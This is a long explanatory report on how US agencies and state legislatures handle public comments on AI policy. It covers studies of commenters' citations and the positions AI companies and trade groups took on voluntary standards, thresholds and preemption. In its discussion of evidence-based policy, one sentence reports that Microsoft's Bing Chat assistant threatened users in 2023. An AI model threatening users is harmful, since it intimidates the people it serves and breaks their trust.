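# What public comment records reveal about industry influence on AI risk standards

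## What is a public comment, and what must a government do with it?

A public comment is a written submission to a government body about a proposed rule, a draft document, a set of questions or a bill. In the United States, anyone may file one. Commenters include companies, researchers, advocacy groups, private citizens and trade associations, which represent many companies in an industry. Federal agencies and state legislatures now write rules and guidance for artificial intelligence, and the comments they receive are among the few public sources in which AI companies state in their own words what they wanted from government.

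A government's obligations to commenters depend on what it is writing. A federal agency that proposes a binding regulation must consider the comments and answer the important ones. An agency that asks general questions or drafts nonbinding guidance can usually read the comments without answering them. A state legislator can ignore letters about a bill.

### Binding federal rules

Congress often passes statutes in broad terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details through regulations, which carry the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes notice-and-comment rulemaking the default method. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the steps. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then takes comments, typically for at least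 30 days and mainly through the website Regulations.gov. Staff must review the comments and may change the proposal. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. An agency can skip this process where it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

The Act's text requires agencies to consider comments but does not mention responding to them. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, traces how courts came to require responses. For decades, courts treated an agency's silence on an important objection as a sign that it had decided arbitrarily, which is a ground for striking down a rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court restated this requirement as a procedural duty to respond to "significant" comments.

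An agency's duty to respond therefore depends largely on what counts as a significant comment. Under a common test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require changing the rule. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried deep in a long advocacy document. Judges still disagree about borderline cases. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same comment from a New York land conservancy on a tax regulation. One found the Treasury's answer too cursory, while the other thought the comment too general to need an answer.

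Courts enforce the duty to answer comments. The D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, ruled for trade associations and gas utilities against the Department of Energy, in part because the department had again failed to explain itself adequately after commenters challenged a key assumption in its analysis. Companies therefore have good reason to file specific, documented objections, but an agency can reject even the most detailed comment if it gives adequate reasons.

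The docket, the official file of a rulemaking, holds the proposal and the submissions, and the final rule adds the agency's written reasons. This public record still has gaps. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, and they had to request 146 of the comments under the Freedom of Information Act because agencies had not made them public. Agencies also write their reasons knowing that a judge may read them, so the reasons justify the decision and need not describe how staff reached it.

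### Requests for information, voluntary guidance and NIST

Much federal AI policy is made less formally. A request for information (RFI) is a published set of questions through which an agency gathers views, often before it has drafted anything. Because an RFI proposes no rule, the duty to respond to comments doesn't apply. It generally doesn't apply to guidance either. The Congressional Research Service (2021), in *Agency Use of Guidance Documents*, explains that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts an agency's interpretations of law and statements of policy from notice and comment, and that such documents are generally not binding. Agencies can still invite comments, and the White House has at times pushed them to, as in a 2007 bulletin that directed them to take comments on economically significant guidance and post responses. Without such an instruction, an agency can adopt some of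 the commenters' suggestions without disclosing which ones or why.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does most of its AI work on these voluntary terms. It is a science agency within the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, tests, guidelines and technical standards, and it does not regulate AI companies. NIST describes itself as a "neutral convener" of organisations with disparate views. (Its newest documents write "SI", for "super intelligence", where older ones have "AI", because an executive order of September 2026 changed the government's vocabulary.)

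NIST's best-known work in the field is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide to managing the risks that AI systems pose to individuals, organisations and society. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released it in January 2023 after an RFI, several drafts opened for comment, and multiple workshops, and is now revising it. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a companion document on the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST still seeks comments on its drafts, and in November 2026 it opened a draft report on attacks against AI systems for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

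The public can read the comments NIST received on drafts of the framework. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists commenters alphabetically, with their files. They include Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the US Chamber of Commerce, Germany's federal office for information security, many private individuals and two anonymous contributors. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has the same format. Anyone can compare the comments with the successive drafts and look for changes. However, neither page includes replies from NIST or shows which suggestions staff accepted or what participants argued at the workshops.

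A company has reason to care about the wording of a document it is free to ignore, because legislatures, courts and customers can all give the document force. Texas is the clearest case. The state's 2025 AI law lets the attorney general seek penalties for violations, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes a defence that depends on substantial compliance with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised risk framework. Because the defence refers to the most recent version, its content changes when NIST rewrites the profile, without a vote by Texas legislators.

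Other states make lighter use of outside standards. In *Incentives or Obligations*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc reports that California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they handle such standards, and that Montana requires organisations using AI in critical infrastructure to take them into account. Colorado's original AI Act went further by requiring organisations that use AI systems to run a risk programme in line with the NIST framework or an equivalent, and it offered them a legal defence for doing so. A later proposal to revise the Act removed these references.

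Fryc also argues that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to decide what counts as reasonable care in negligence suits. The evidence for this is thinner. The two decisions Fryc quotes, from 2000 and 2012, involve a school district and a cruise line. They support the general rule that voluntary standards can be evidence of reasonable care, but both predate the AI RMF. Private contracts are a simpler way to make the framework enforceable, since a bank whose software supplier agrees to follow it can sue if the supplier doesn't.

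### Letters, testimony and witness slips on state bills

State legislatures have no equivalent of the federal duty to respond to comments. The closest they have to a comment file is the letters that groups send for or against a bill, the positions that committee staff list in their analyses, and testimony at hearings.

In California, groups file position letters through an online portal that is open to legislators and their staff but not to the public. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation, reports that the letters are public records and that the legislature usually provides them on request. But each bill requires a separate request, and the legislature considers more than 2,000 bills a year, each of which can draw dozens of letters. The legislature refused to give CalMatters the letters as they arrived. In February 2026, two Assembly members introduced bills to publish the letters online,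 as Hawaii already does with its own. Neither bill received a hearing in the Assembly Rules Committee, according to California Insider's *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*.

Most people therefore learn about the letters from the analysis that staff write before a hearing. A detailed example is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025), a bill on the most powerful AI models. Staff summarised the bill and its recent amendments, reprinted long extracts from two letters, and listed supporters and opponents. One letter, from the AI company Anthropic, supported the bill. The other, a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, criticised it. Staff cut parts of the joint letter and warned that some groups might not have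 had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Critics also complain that staff choose and frame the material. Jerry Hill, a former state senator, told CalMatters that some analyses were slanted.

Committees also follow different rules for these lists, which affects any count of the names in them. The SB 53 analysis listed "oppose unless amended" under a separate heading. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) counts that position as opposition and leaves "support if amended" off the list, though staff read the letters and keep them on file. Another committee's policy, in the California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*, excludes both kinds of conditional position. The California Senate Appropriations Committee lists no positions in its fiscal analyses.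 A list can therefore omit a company that offered support in return for a change, even though such letters are the most useful for studying influence.

Illinois also uses the witness slip, a short electronic form on which a person or organisation registers a position before a committee hearing. People can also send written testimony, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Remote Committee Hearing Process* (2025) requires at least an hour before a House hearing. A slip is good evidence of someone's position but not of their reasons for it. Linking a slip to a proposal can also be difficult, because Illinois lawmakers can move the proposal into a different bill by amendment. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2643*, a bill from Representative Martin McLaughlin, would transfer slips to the new bill along with the proposal, which suggests that they currently stay with the original bill.

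### Influence, access, agreement and capture

Influence is a change in a government's decision that would not have happened without a group's action. This definition is hard to meet because nobody can observe what the government would have done if the group had not acted. Researchers have developed several imperfect ways to estimate this.

If a trade association asks an agency to drop a reporting requirement and the final rule omits it, the comment may have persuaded the agency. But staff may already have planned the cut, or a university may have made the same argument better. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews significant rules before publication, may also have insisted on the cut. The association influenced the rule only if its own action changed the outcome. Researchers call the degree of match between a request and the final text *preference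 attainment*, which is much easier to measure than influence.

Access is the chance to be heard, whether in a comment period, a meeting or a private negotiation. Comment periods give everyone a little access. Levin, summarising the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, notes that writing a rule involves many consultations that exclude the general public, and that officials reading comments tend to pay closest attention to industry and other experienced participants. That kind of access makes influence more likely, but it is not the same as influence, since a company can have ten meetings and get nothing it asked for.

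Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. It is a more serious charge than influence because it implies that the public lost out. A company that gets a drafting error in a definition corrected has influenced the text and may well have improved it. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. They also discuss *information capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for the control that regulated parties gain through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. The duty to respond can make this worse, since a well-funded group can swamp an agency with material that its staff must work through.

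### Three industry positions

Industry requests on AI often concern the choice between three kinds of regulation. The first is **voluntary frameworks** such as the AI RMF. Supporters prefer these to binding duties because an agency can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a company can abandon a voluntary practice once it becomes expensive. Anthropic made a version of this objection in its SB 53 letter, warning that competition could push developers to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

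Supporters of **sector-specific rules** believe that the danger of an AI system depends on its use, and that the regulator who already knows a field should oversee AI there. Bank supervision is a current example. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026).

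The weakness of this approach is that a general-purpose model can create risks before anyone uses it in a bank or a hospital, when no sector's regulator is responsible for it. The Texas law also regulates uses of AI rather than the power of the models, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out, but it applies across sectors.

The remaining position is opposition to **frontier-model thresholds**, the cut-offs that decide which advanced models or developers a law covers. SB 53 has two. The bill covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training. A covered developer has heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

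Groups that object to a threshold may oppose the whole law, want a higher cut-off that spares more developers, or want the law to measure something else. The three business associations in the SB 53 analysis objected to the revenue test, arguing that small developers can also build dangerous models and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Taken at face value, their argument implies that the heavier duties should apply to more developers, but the same letter asked for lighter penalties and more time to correct violations.

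## Who comments on AI policy, and what evidence do they supply?

Individuals file most comments on federal AI policy, but companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups write most of the long ones. Tran and colleagues, who give the most detailed account of the evidence these commenters offer, found that companies cite fewer sources than other organisations do in comments of the same length. This casts some doubt on the theory that companies persuade regulators by supplying more documentation than everyone else, although the study did not measure whether any comment changed a decision.

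### Who files comments

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "large language model" and "open weight model", and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Together, these dockets had drawn 13,698 comments.

Most of the comments were short. The team dropped 10,452 that were under two pages because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals had written 8,327 of these, and nearly all the rest were form letters. The team also removed near-identical comments from organised campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of them, more than any other group. The results therefore cover long comments, mostly from organisations, and include little of what ordinary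 citizens told the government.

The two-page rule probably removed some expert comments too. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026 on all subjects, not only AI. They had a language model label about 6,000 comments as the work of specialists or generalists, trained a simpler classifier on those labels, and ran it on 8.27 million comments. They defined a specialist as someone who gives the agency information it would not already have, drawn from law, science, an industry or a job, and a generalist as someone who expresses a preference. A short comment could count as specialist, and nearly one in ten comments from individuals were technical.

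Spangher and colleagues also put the overall share of specialist comments at about 30%, which appears inconsistent with their own counts. Individuals wrote about 7.7 million of the 8.27 million comments. Even if every comment from an organisation were specialist, the overall share would be about 17%. The two percentages may describe different sets of comments. Only one human annotator checked the model's specialist labels, reviewing seven comments and agreeing with the model on all of them.

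The mix of commenters depends partly on how a government runs its consultation. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found large differences among them and linked these to outreach, consultation design and local concerns. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the submissions, firms about 24% and non-profit groups about 14%. When few citizens comment, it may only be because few heard about the consultation.

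### What commenters cite

Tran and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract every sentence with a link, footnote or reference from thousands of pages, along with the source cited. They tested the model against comments they had annotated by hand. It found about 90% of the citing sentences they had marked, and about 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. For links and footnotes, both figures were between 80% and 82%. Errors on this scale would distort a comparison between groups only if the model handled one group's comments worse than another's.

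The team then sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Websites made up 54%. This catch-all category includes news stories, social media posts, company blogs and technical reports hosted online.

Longer comments contain more citations, so a simple count would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each group with businesses using a regression, a statistical model that estimates the difference between groups while holding other factors fixed. The model adjusted for comment length, for organisations that commented repeatedly, and for dockets that invited more citations than others.

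In this model, a typical business comment of average length had about four citations. Comments of the same length from civil society organisations had 2.32 times as many (plausible range 1.83 to 2.95), those from universities 2.40 times as many, and those from trade associations 1.67 times as many. Doubling a comment's length was also associated with about 2.4 times as many citations.

The table shows each group's citations as a multiple of the number in business comments of the same length. The figures in the four source-type columns combine coefficients from a second model in the study's appendix.

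| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.15 | 2.13 | 3.05 | 1.68 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.47 | 2.04 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| University | 2.40 | 7.84 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 1.42 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.56 | 3.33 | 2.78 | 1.61 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

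Universities cite more sources than businesses almost entirely because they cite more research articles. Their other differences from businesses are too uncertain to rely on. Civil society organisations lead businesses in every column, so they seem to cite more of every type of source. The figures for government bodies, meaning public agencies that comment on another agency's docket, are the least certain in the table. Businesses rely heavily on websites, citing 83% fewer research articles and 94% fewer legal sources than websites.

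### Self-citation and preprints

Commenters can cite their own publications as evidence. Earlier research on public health consultations found that food companies did this more than other commenters, and Tran and colleagues expected the same of AI companies. They counted any citation of the commenter's own website, or of a paper with an author from the same organisation, as a self-citation.

About half of the comments from businesses contained a self-citation, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences between types of commenter after correcting for the number of comparisons. Self-citation was concentrated in a small group of organisations, with 38 of the 779 commenters in this analysis making about 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The measure may undercount self-citations by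 businesses, since authorship records are more complete for research articles than for web pages.

Among the research articles cited in university comments, 40.3% were the university's own work, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures contradict the paper's discussion section, which states that businesses most often refer to their own research. Of the 117 self-cited articles from businesses, 64.1% were preprints, or papers posted before peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. An official who receives a company's own unreviewed paper has less outside assurance that the findings are sound. However, 117 articles is a small sample, and the researchers offer the pattern only as a lead for further study.

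Citing preprints in general is not specific to industry. Preprints made up 41.9% of citations to research articles, and differences between groups in how often they cited preprints disappeared once the model accounted for comment length and individual organisations' habits. Of the distinct preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. AI researchers routinely publish preprints, and a commenter who waited for peer review would often miss the comment deadline.

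### Companies and their trade associations

Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did and government documents about twice as often, but there was no clear difference in how often the two groups cited research articles. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which firms rely on informal sources and their trade associations make the legal and regulatory case.

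Such a division would make practical sense. Legal objections are the comments an agency writing a binding rule most needs to address, and an association can spread the cost of preparing them across its members. A company knows its own products better than any association does. But the study compared only the averages for the two groups. It did not pair companies with the associations they belong to, or check whether the two filed complementary comments in the same docket, so the pattern could equally arise because associations employ more regulatory lawyers.

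The study's main finding, that "industry" cites less evidence, applies to individual firms. Civil society organisations cited about 1.4 times as many sources as trade associations, but that difference was not statistically significant. A company that cites few sources in its own letter may be relying on its trade association to provide the evidence.

### Does the evidence fit information capture?

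These findings bear on Wagner's (2010) theory in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. She argues that administrative law puts almost no limit on how much material participants can send to an agency, but requires the agency to consider all of it. This gives participants a strong incentive to send too much, and she calls the lack of any check on this "filter failure".

Letters, calls, meetings, formal comments and petitions for reconsideration pile up over the life of a rule. Groups with less money can't keep reading and responding, so they drop out. The agency then loses the critics who would have pointed out weak or irrelevant claims, and the best-resourced party comes to dominate the outcome. This can happen without anyone intending it and without officials sympathising with industry. Wagner drew her examples from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution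 and toxic substances, which are highly technical and hard for the public to follow.

Tran and colleagues found that companies cite the least of any type of organisation, while civil society groups still write well-sourced comments. Under information capture, one would expect companies to supply the most technical material and their critics to fall silent. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of such capture.

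The word "alone" matters because the test leaves out much of what Wagner describes. Her theory is about volume, but the regression holds length constant. A company that sends 60 pages with 40 citations gives officials far more to work through than a charity that sends 10 pages with 15, yet the charity scores higher once length is held constant. The researchers also excluded reports and articles attached to comment letters, and they had no data on calls or meetings.

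Citations are also only one form of technical information. A company's internal test results, engineering data and cost estimates often have no published source to cite. Outsiders are least able to check this information, so a comment with few footnotes may still give its author an advantage. A smaller problem is that the extraction rules did not count a discussion of the NIST framework by name as a citation unless it included a link or footnote.

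Wagner's theory is also weaker when applied to AI policy, because it concerns binding rules, where the agency has to deal with everything it receives. Many AI dockets are requests for information, which carry no duty to respond, so an overloaded agency can stop reading.

Spangher and colleagues, who studied a much larger collection of comments, reach the opposite conclusion. They sorted the claims in comments by main theme and found that 63% of industry's claims concerned economic costs and benefits, while 67% of law firms' claims concerned legal and constitutional points. Individuals' claims were spread across the environment, health, fairness and other concerns. The researchers think this confirms Wagner's theory, because agencies must consider costs and legal authority.

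The study shows that well-resourced commenters argue in terms that agencies have to address, which may well help those commenters. It does not show that they overwhelm the agency, because it does not measure excess information or count the groups that gave up. Companies would write about costs and law firms about law in either case. A direct test would follow the same organisations through a long rulemaking on AI and record which were still taking part at the end.

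### Supplying evidence and being heeded

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using the political scientist Roger Pielke's typology. They cast businesses as *issue advocates*, who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a favoured policy, and civil society organisations as *honest brokers*, who bring in evidence that keeps a range of options open. They cast universities and government bodies as close to *science arbiters*, who answer factual questions.

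The label of honest broker is the hardest to accept, because an advocacy group can cite 30 sources of every type in support of a single ban. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment endorses or examine how commenters used each citation. They also suggest that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors, which fits the self-citation results better.

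Good evidence may help a comment influence a rule, but it does not guarantee results. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Spangher and colleagues looked for traces of comments in final rules on all subjects. They examined 1,000 cases in which their software had matched a comment to a provision that an agency had changed or added. A language model classified 13.8% of them as cases where the agency had adopted the commenter's own wording, and another 15.8% as cases where it had met the concern in different words. The rates for all comments would be lower, because this sample included only comments that already matched altered text. Shared wording can also come from elsewhere, such as a second commenter who proposed the same phrase.

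*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the topics in letters about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with the topics in the plan itself. Individuals wrote mostly about the effects of AI on life, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Companies may have cited fewer sources in these letters too, but if so, that did not keep their concerns out of the plan. The overlap does not prove that companies influenced the plan, because the administration may have shared their priorities before it asked for comments.

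### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Tran and colleagues also argue that companies' sparse citations conflict with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". They describe those calls as a potential tactic for delaying regulation. Their data can't settle whether that is the motive, because they did not check whether the firms that call for evidence are the ones that supply little of it.

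*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy needs evidence but argues that too high a standard of proof favours inaction, partly because AI companies control so much of the evidence. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. Some social harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens.

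Casper and colleagues also draw on history. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research long after there was good reason to act. The paper places a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against a California AI bill, and invites readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the later argument is wrong, because people who sincerely doubt a risk and people who want to stall will both ask for more evidence.

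There is also a serious case for requiring strong evidence before regulating AI. Casper and colleagues quote an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that lawmakers should first establish what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. A law written without that knowledge can target the wrong systems. For instance, training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, so a rule that relies on it may restrict harmless large models and fail to cover dangerous small ones.

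Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, and they accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay these. Process rules govern how developers work, through duties such as registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. If a compute threshold covers the wrong company, that company has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

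This is a good answer to the general demand for delay, but it depends on process rules imposing little burden. Casper and colleagues call the burden of misdirected paperwork practically negligible but don't estimate it. They note that leading developers have already committed to several of the practices, but this is little evidence of the burden on smaller firms. They also acknowledge that reporting duties could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits, and reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded people to act.

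A company whose comment asks the government to wait for evidence has a stronger case if it also supports the reporting rules that would supply that evidence. If it opposes those rules, it is more reasonable to suspect it of stalling, unless it can show that the rules would cost more than the information is worth.

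## What have AI companies and trade groups asked for?

In early 2025, most AI companies and their trade groups asked the federal government for voluntary standards, a national policy that would override state AI laws, and help with energy and infrastructure. They disagreed about whether developers should have to test their models, whether to restrict open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and how much compliance work a start-up can handle.

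Many AI companies and trade groups responded to the same request for information (RFI), which makes it easy to compare what they asked for. The White House issued the RFI in February 2025 to prepare its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates.

### How Harvard researchers sorted the responses

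For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 of the responses, including 31 from technology companies, investors and industry associations. They also used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the full set by type of institution and by outlook, with up to two outlooks per comment. The table shows the six outlooks and some of the organisations the researchers associate with them.

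| Outlook | Main concern | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Fast development with little regulation | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, True Ventures |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Microsoft, IBM, Intel |
| Open AI innovator | Open-source models and open data | Meta, IBM, US Chamber of Commerce |
| Safety advocate | Catastrophic and long-term risks | Anthropic, Intel |
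| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset against rival countries | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Public interest AI | Rights, inclusion and public welfare | Advocacy groups and few companies |

The team first compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on the outlook about 85% of the time. These figures measure how consistent the labels were, but two models can make the same mistake. The team later refined its instructions and corrected a few errors by hand, but it did not report how often the final labels matched a human reader's.

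The instructions to Gemini probably inflated the number of comments labelled "national security hawk". Gemini had to apply that label to any comment that emphasised American leadership in a global race, and usually could not label it "responsible AI advocate" as well, even if the comment discussed managing risk. Because the RFI itself sought ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", many commenters would have repeated that language whatever their main concern was.

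The count of industry comments has a more serious flaw: the researchers put every trade association in "Civil Society", along with large companies outside technology such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The software industry's association, BSA, is therefore in the same group as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, and thousands of private citizens. After discarding 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, the researchers counted 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" (which includes venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "Civil Society". On these figures, industry sent less than 3% of the comments, but that share excludes the trade associations and companies counted as civil society.

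The true industry share must be higher, though the paper does not report how many trade associations commented. Gemini also tagged trade associations separately, and the team published the data, so other researchers could correct part of the count. The flaw matters less for the 45 responses the researchers read themselves, because they discuss trade associations as a distinct group there.

### Voluntary standards

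BSA asked for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard for AI governance". It warned that separate rules from every agency and all 50 states would "confuse and inhibit" companies that develop or adopt AI. IBM wanted companies to assess their own high-risk systems voluntarily instead of facing mandatory outside audits. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, told the White House that NIST had used the company's adoption of the AI RMF as its first industry case study.

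ServiceNow, another business software company, asked for "voluntary—rather than compulsory—standards" on testing, security and documentation. Carvão and colleagues quote the same phrase from Johnson & Johnson's letter. The two companies may have drawn on a common source, such as a trade association's draft. If so, counting their letters separately would overstate how many companies reached the same view independently.

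Supporters value flexibility and the chance for AI developers to help write the standards. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, said that governance should evolve along with AI products and praised the NIST framework as the result of "robust public-private partnership", according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*.

The main objection to voluntary governance is that the least careful companies can decline to take part. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI systems once they are in use, describes voluntary governance as "a floor that binds only the signatories" and gives adoption of the NIST framework as an example. The paper does find some value in voluntary commitments. Anthropic, for instance, chose to let users see its models' reasoning though no law required it.

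### Rules for particular uses and sectors

Few of these companies opposed all regulation. Microsoft and IBM supported rules for particular sectors, based on existing law and proportionate to risk. IBM wanted controls to focus on the AI uses most dangerous to people. Google illustrated this point, writing that "autocorrect features don't pose the same risks (or benefits)" as AI in an emergency room. Because the same model can power both products, a rule strict enough for emergency rooms would be too strict for autocorrect.

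According to a comparison of the submissions by Just Security, a law and policy publication, Google also argued that developers should provide information about how they trained a model, while the companies that deploy it should be liable for misuse in their own applications. This division is reasonable where a developer cannot see or control what its customers do, but it would also shift legal risk from companies like Google to their customers.

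*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) makes a theoretical case against regulating only how AI is used. It models AI development as a game with two companies. The first builds a general-purpose system and chooses its level of safety and performance, and the second adapts the system to a particular field. A regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either company or both. In the model, a weak standard for only the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, probably because the first company can do less on safety when the law requires the second to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance.

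The result is a warning about one kind of rule, specifically when its standards are weak. It does not show that any existing law has backfired. A strict rule for hospitals might push them to demand safer models from developers.

### Rules based on a model's size or mathematics

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the fullest case against regulating models by their technical features. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), who runs the firm's AI policy work, objects to laws that "categorize models based on the math that is used to create them", such as those that apply above a certain amount of training compute.

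Perault argues that such rules protect the companies that are already ahead, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up cannot. He also argues that the rules do little for consumers, since a criminal who uses AI to commit fraud is equally guilty whether or not the developer filed paperwork. He adds that Congress never regulated the basic protocols of the internet, and that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but doesn't regulate how companies make hammers.

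The comparison to hammers is selective, since governments do regulate how companies make medicines and aircraft. Whether a model is more like a hammer or like those products depends on how much harm it could do and whether anyone could stop it after release. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines AI agents that carry out 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer, who might have prevented most of them, would have little duty to act.

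The argument about cost is stronger, but it depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which would exclude nearly every start-up. Ball, a policy analyst who is sceptical of central regulators, explains that a threshold based on compute is less reliable because a fixed cut-off covers more models as the technology advances, including those of smaller firms. Some early thresholds also missed "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Ball would regulate the largest AI developers as companies and cover everything they build. He therefore accepts much of Perault's criticism of thresholds but rejects the conclusion that the law should ignore development.

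### Federal preemption of state laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws had the widest support among the companies. OpenAI warned of a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation", and Meta of an "unworkable regulatory environment". The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, wrote that differing state laws would hurt "startups with limited resources" most. Andreessen Horowitz argued on constitutional grounds that Congress should take the lead in regulating AI models because they are sold nationwide.

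The Business Roundtable had the best evidence because it could cite companies' experience with data privacy laws. It said companies already struggle to comply with laws that differ from state to state. Its members would face the same problem if each state defined a risky AI system differently.

Companies and trade groups differed in how much preemption they wanted. Google asked for preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, though it also wanted a national approach to privacy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted federal law to fully displace state law on frontier models but would let states fill gaps and address local concerns. The Business Roundtable asked for "strong preemption" within a federal law that would also protect consumers.

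These differences matter because preemption can remove state rules without replacing them. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* makes this objection to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate removed. It argues that supporters wanted exclusive federal control to let AI develop in a "regulatory vacuum". A company that asks for both preemption and voluntary federal standards is in effect asking for no binding AI-specific rules at either level, though general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety would still apply.

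Civil society groups also saw value in the states' work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that state legislatures had begun to address fairness questions that Congress had left open. The National Conference of State Legislatures asked for collaboration between levels of government.

### Requests for government help

Many of the same companies wanted the government to do more in other areas. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and Amazon asked for investment in power generation and transmission. The National Venture Capital Association wanted federal grants for start-ups to continue. OpenAI called its right to train models on copyrighted material a "matter of national security". The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, objected to companies using its members' work without permission.

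These requests make it harder to measure how well industry did. A plan that speeds up permits for power lines would grant a request made in many of the letters without settling any of the disputes about AI regulation.

### Where companies disagree

Anthropic differed most from the others on testing. It wrote that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". It also wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute, then the government's centre for testing advanced models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with a single federal point of contact. Google supported working with the government to evaluate security threats but opposed mandatory disclosures that could expose trade secrets or help attackers.

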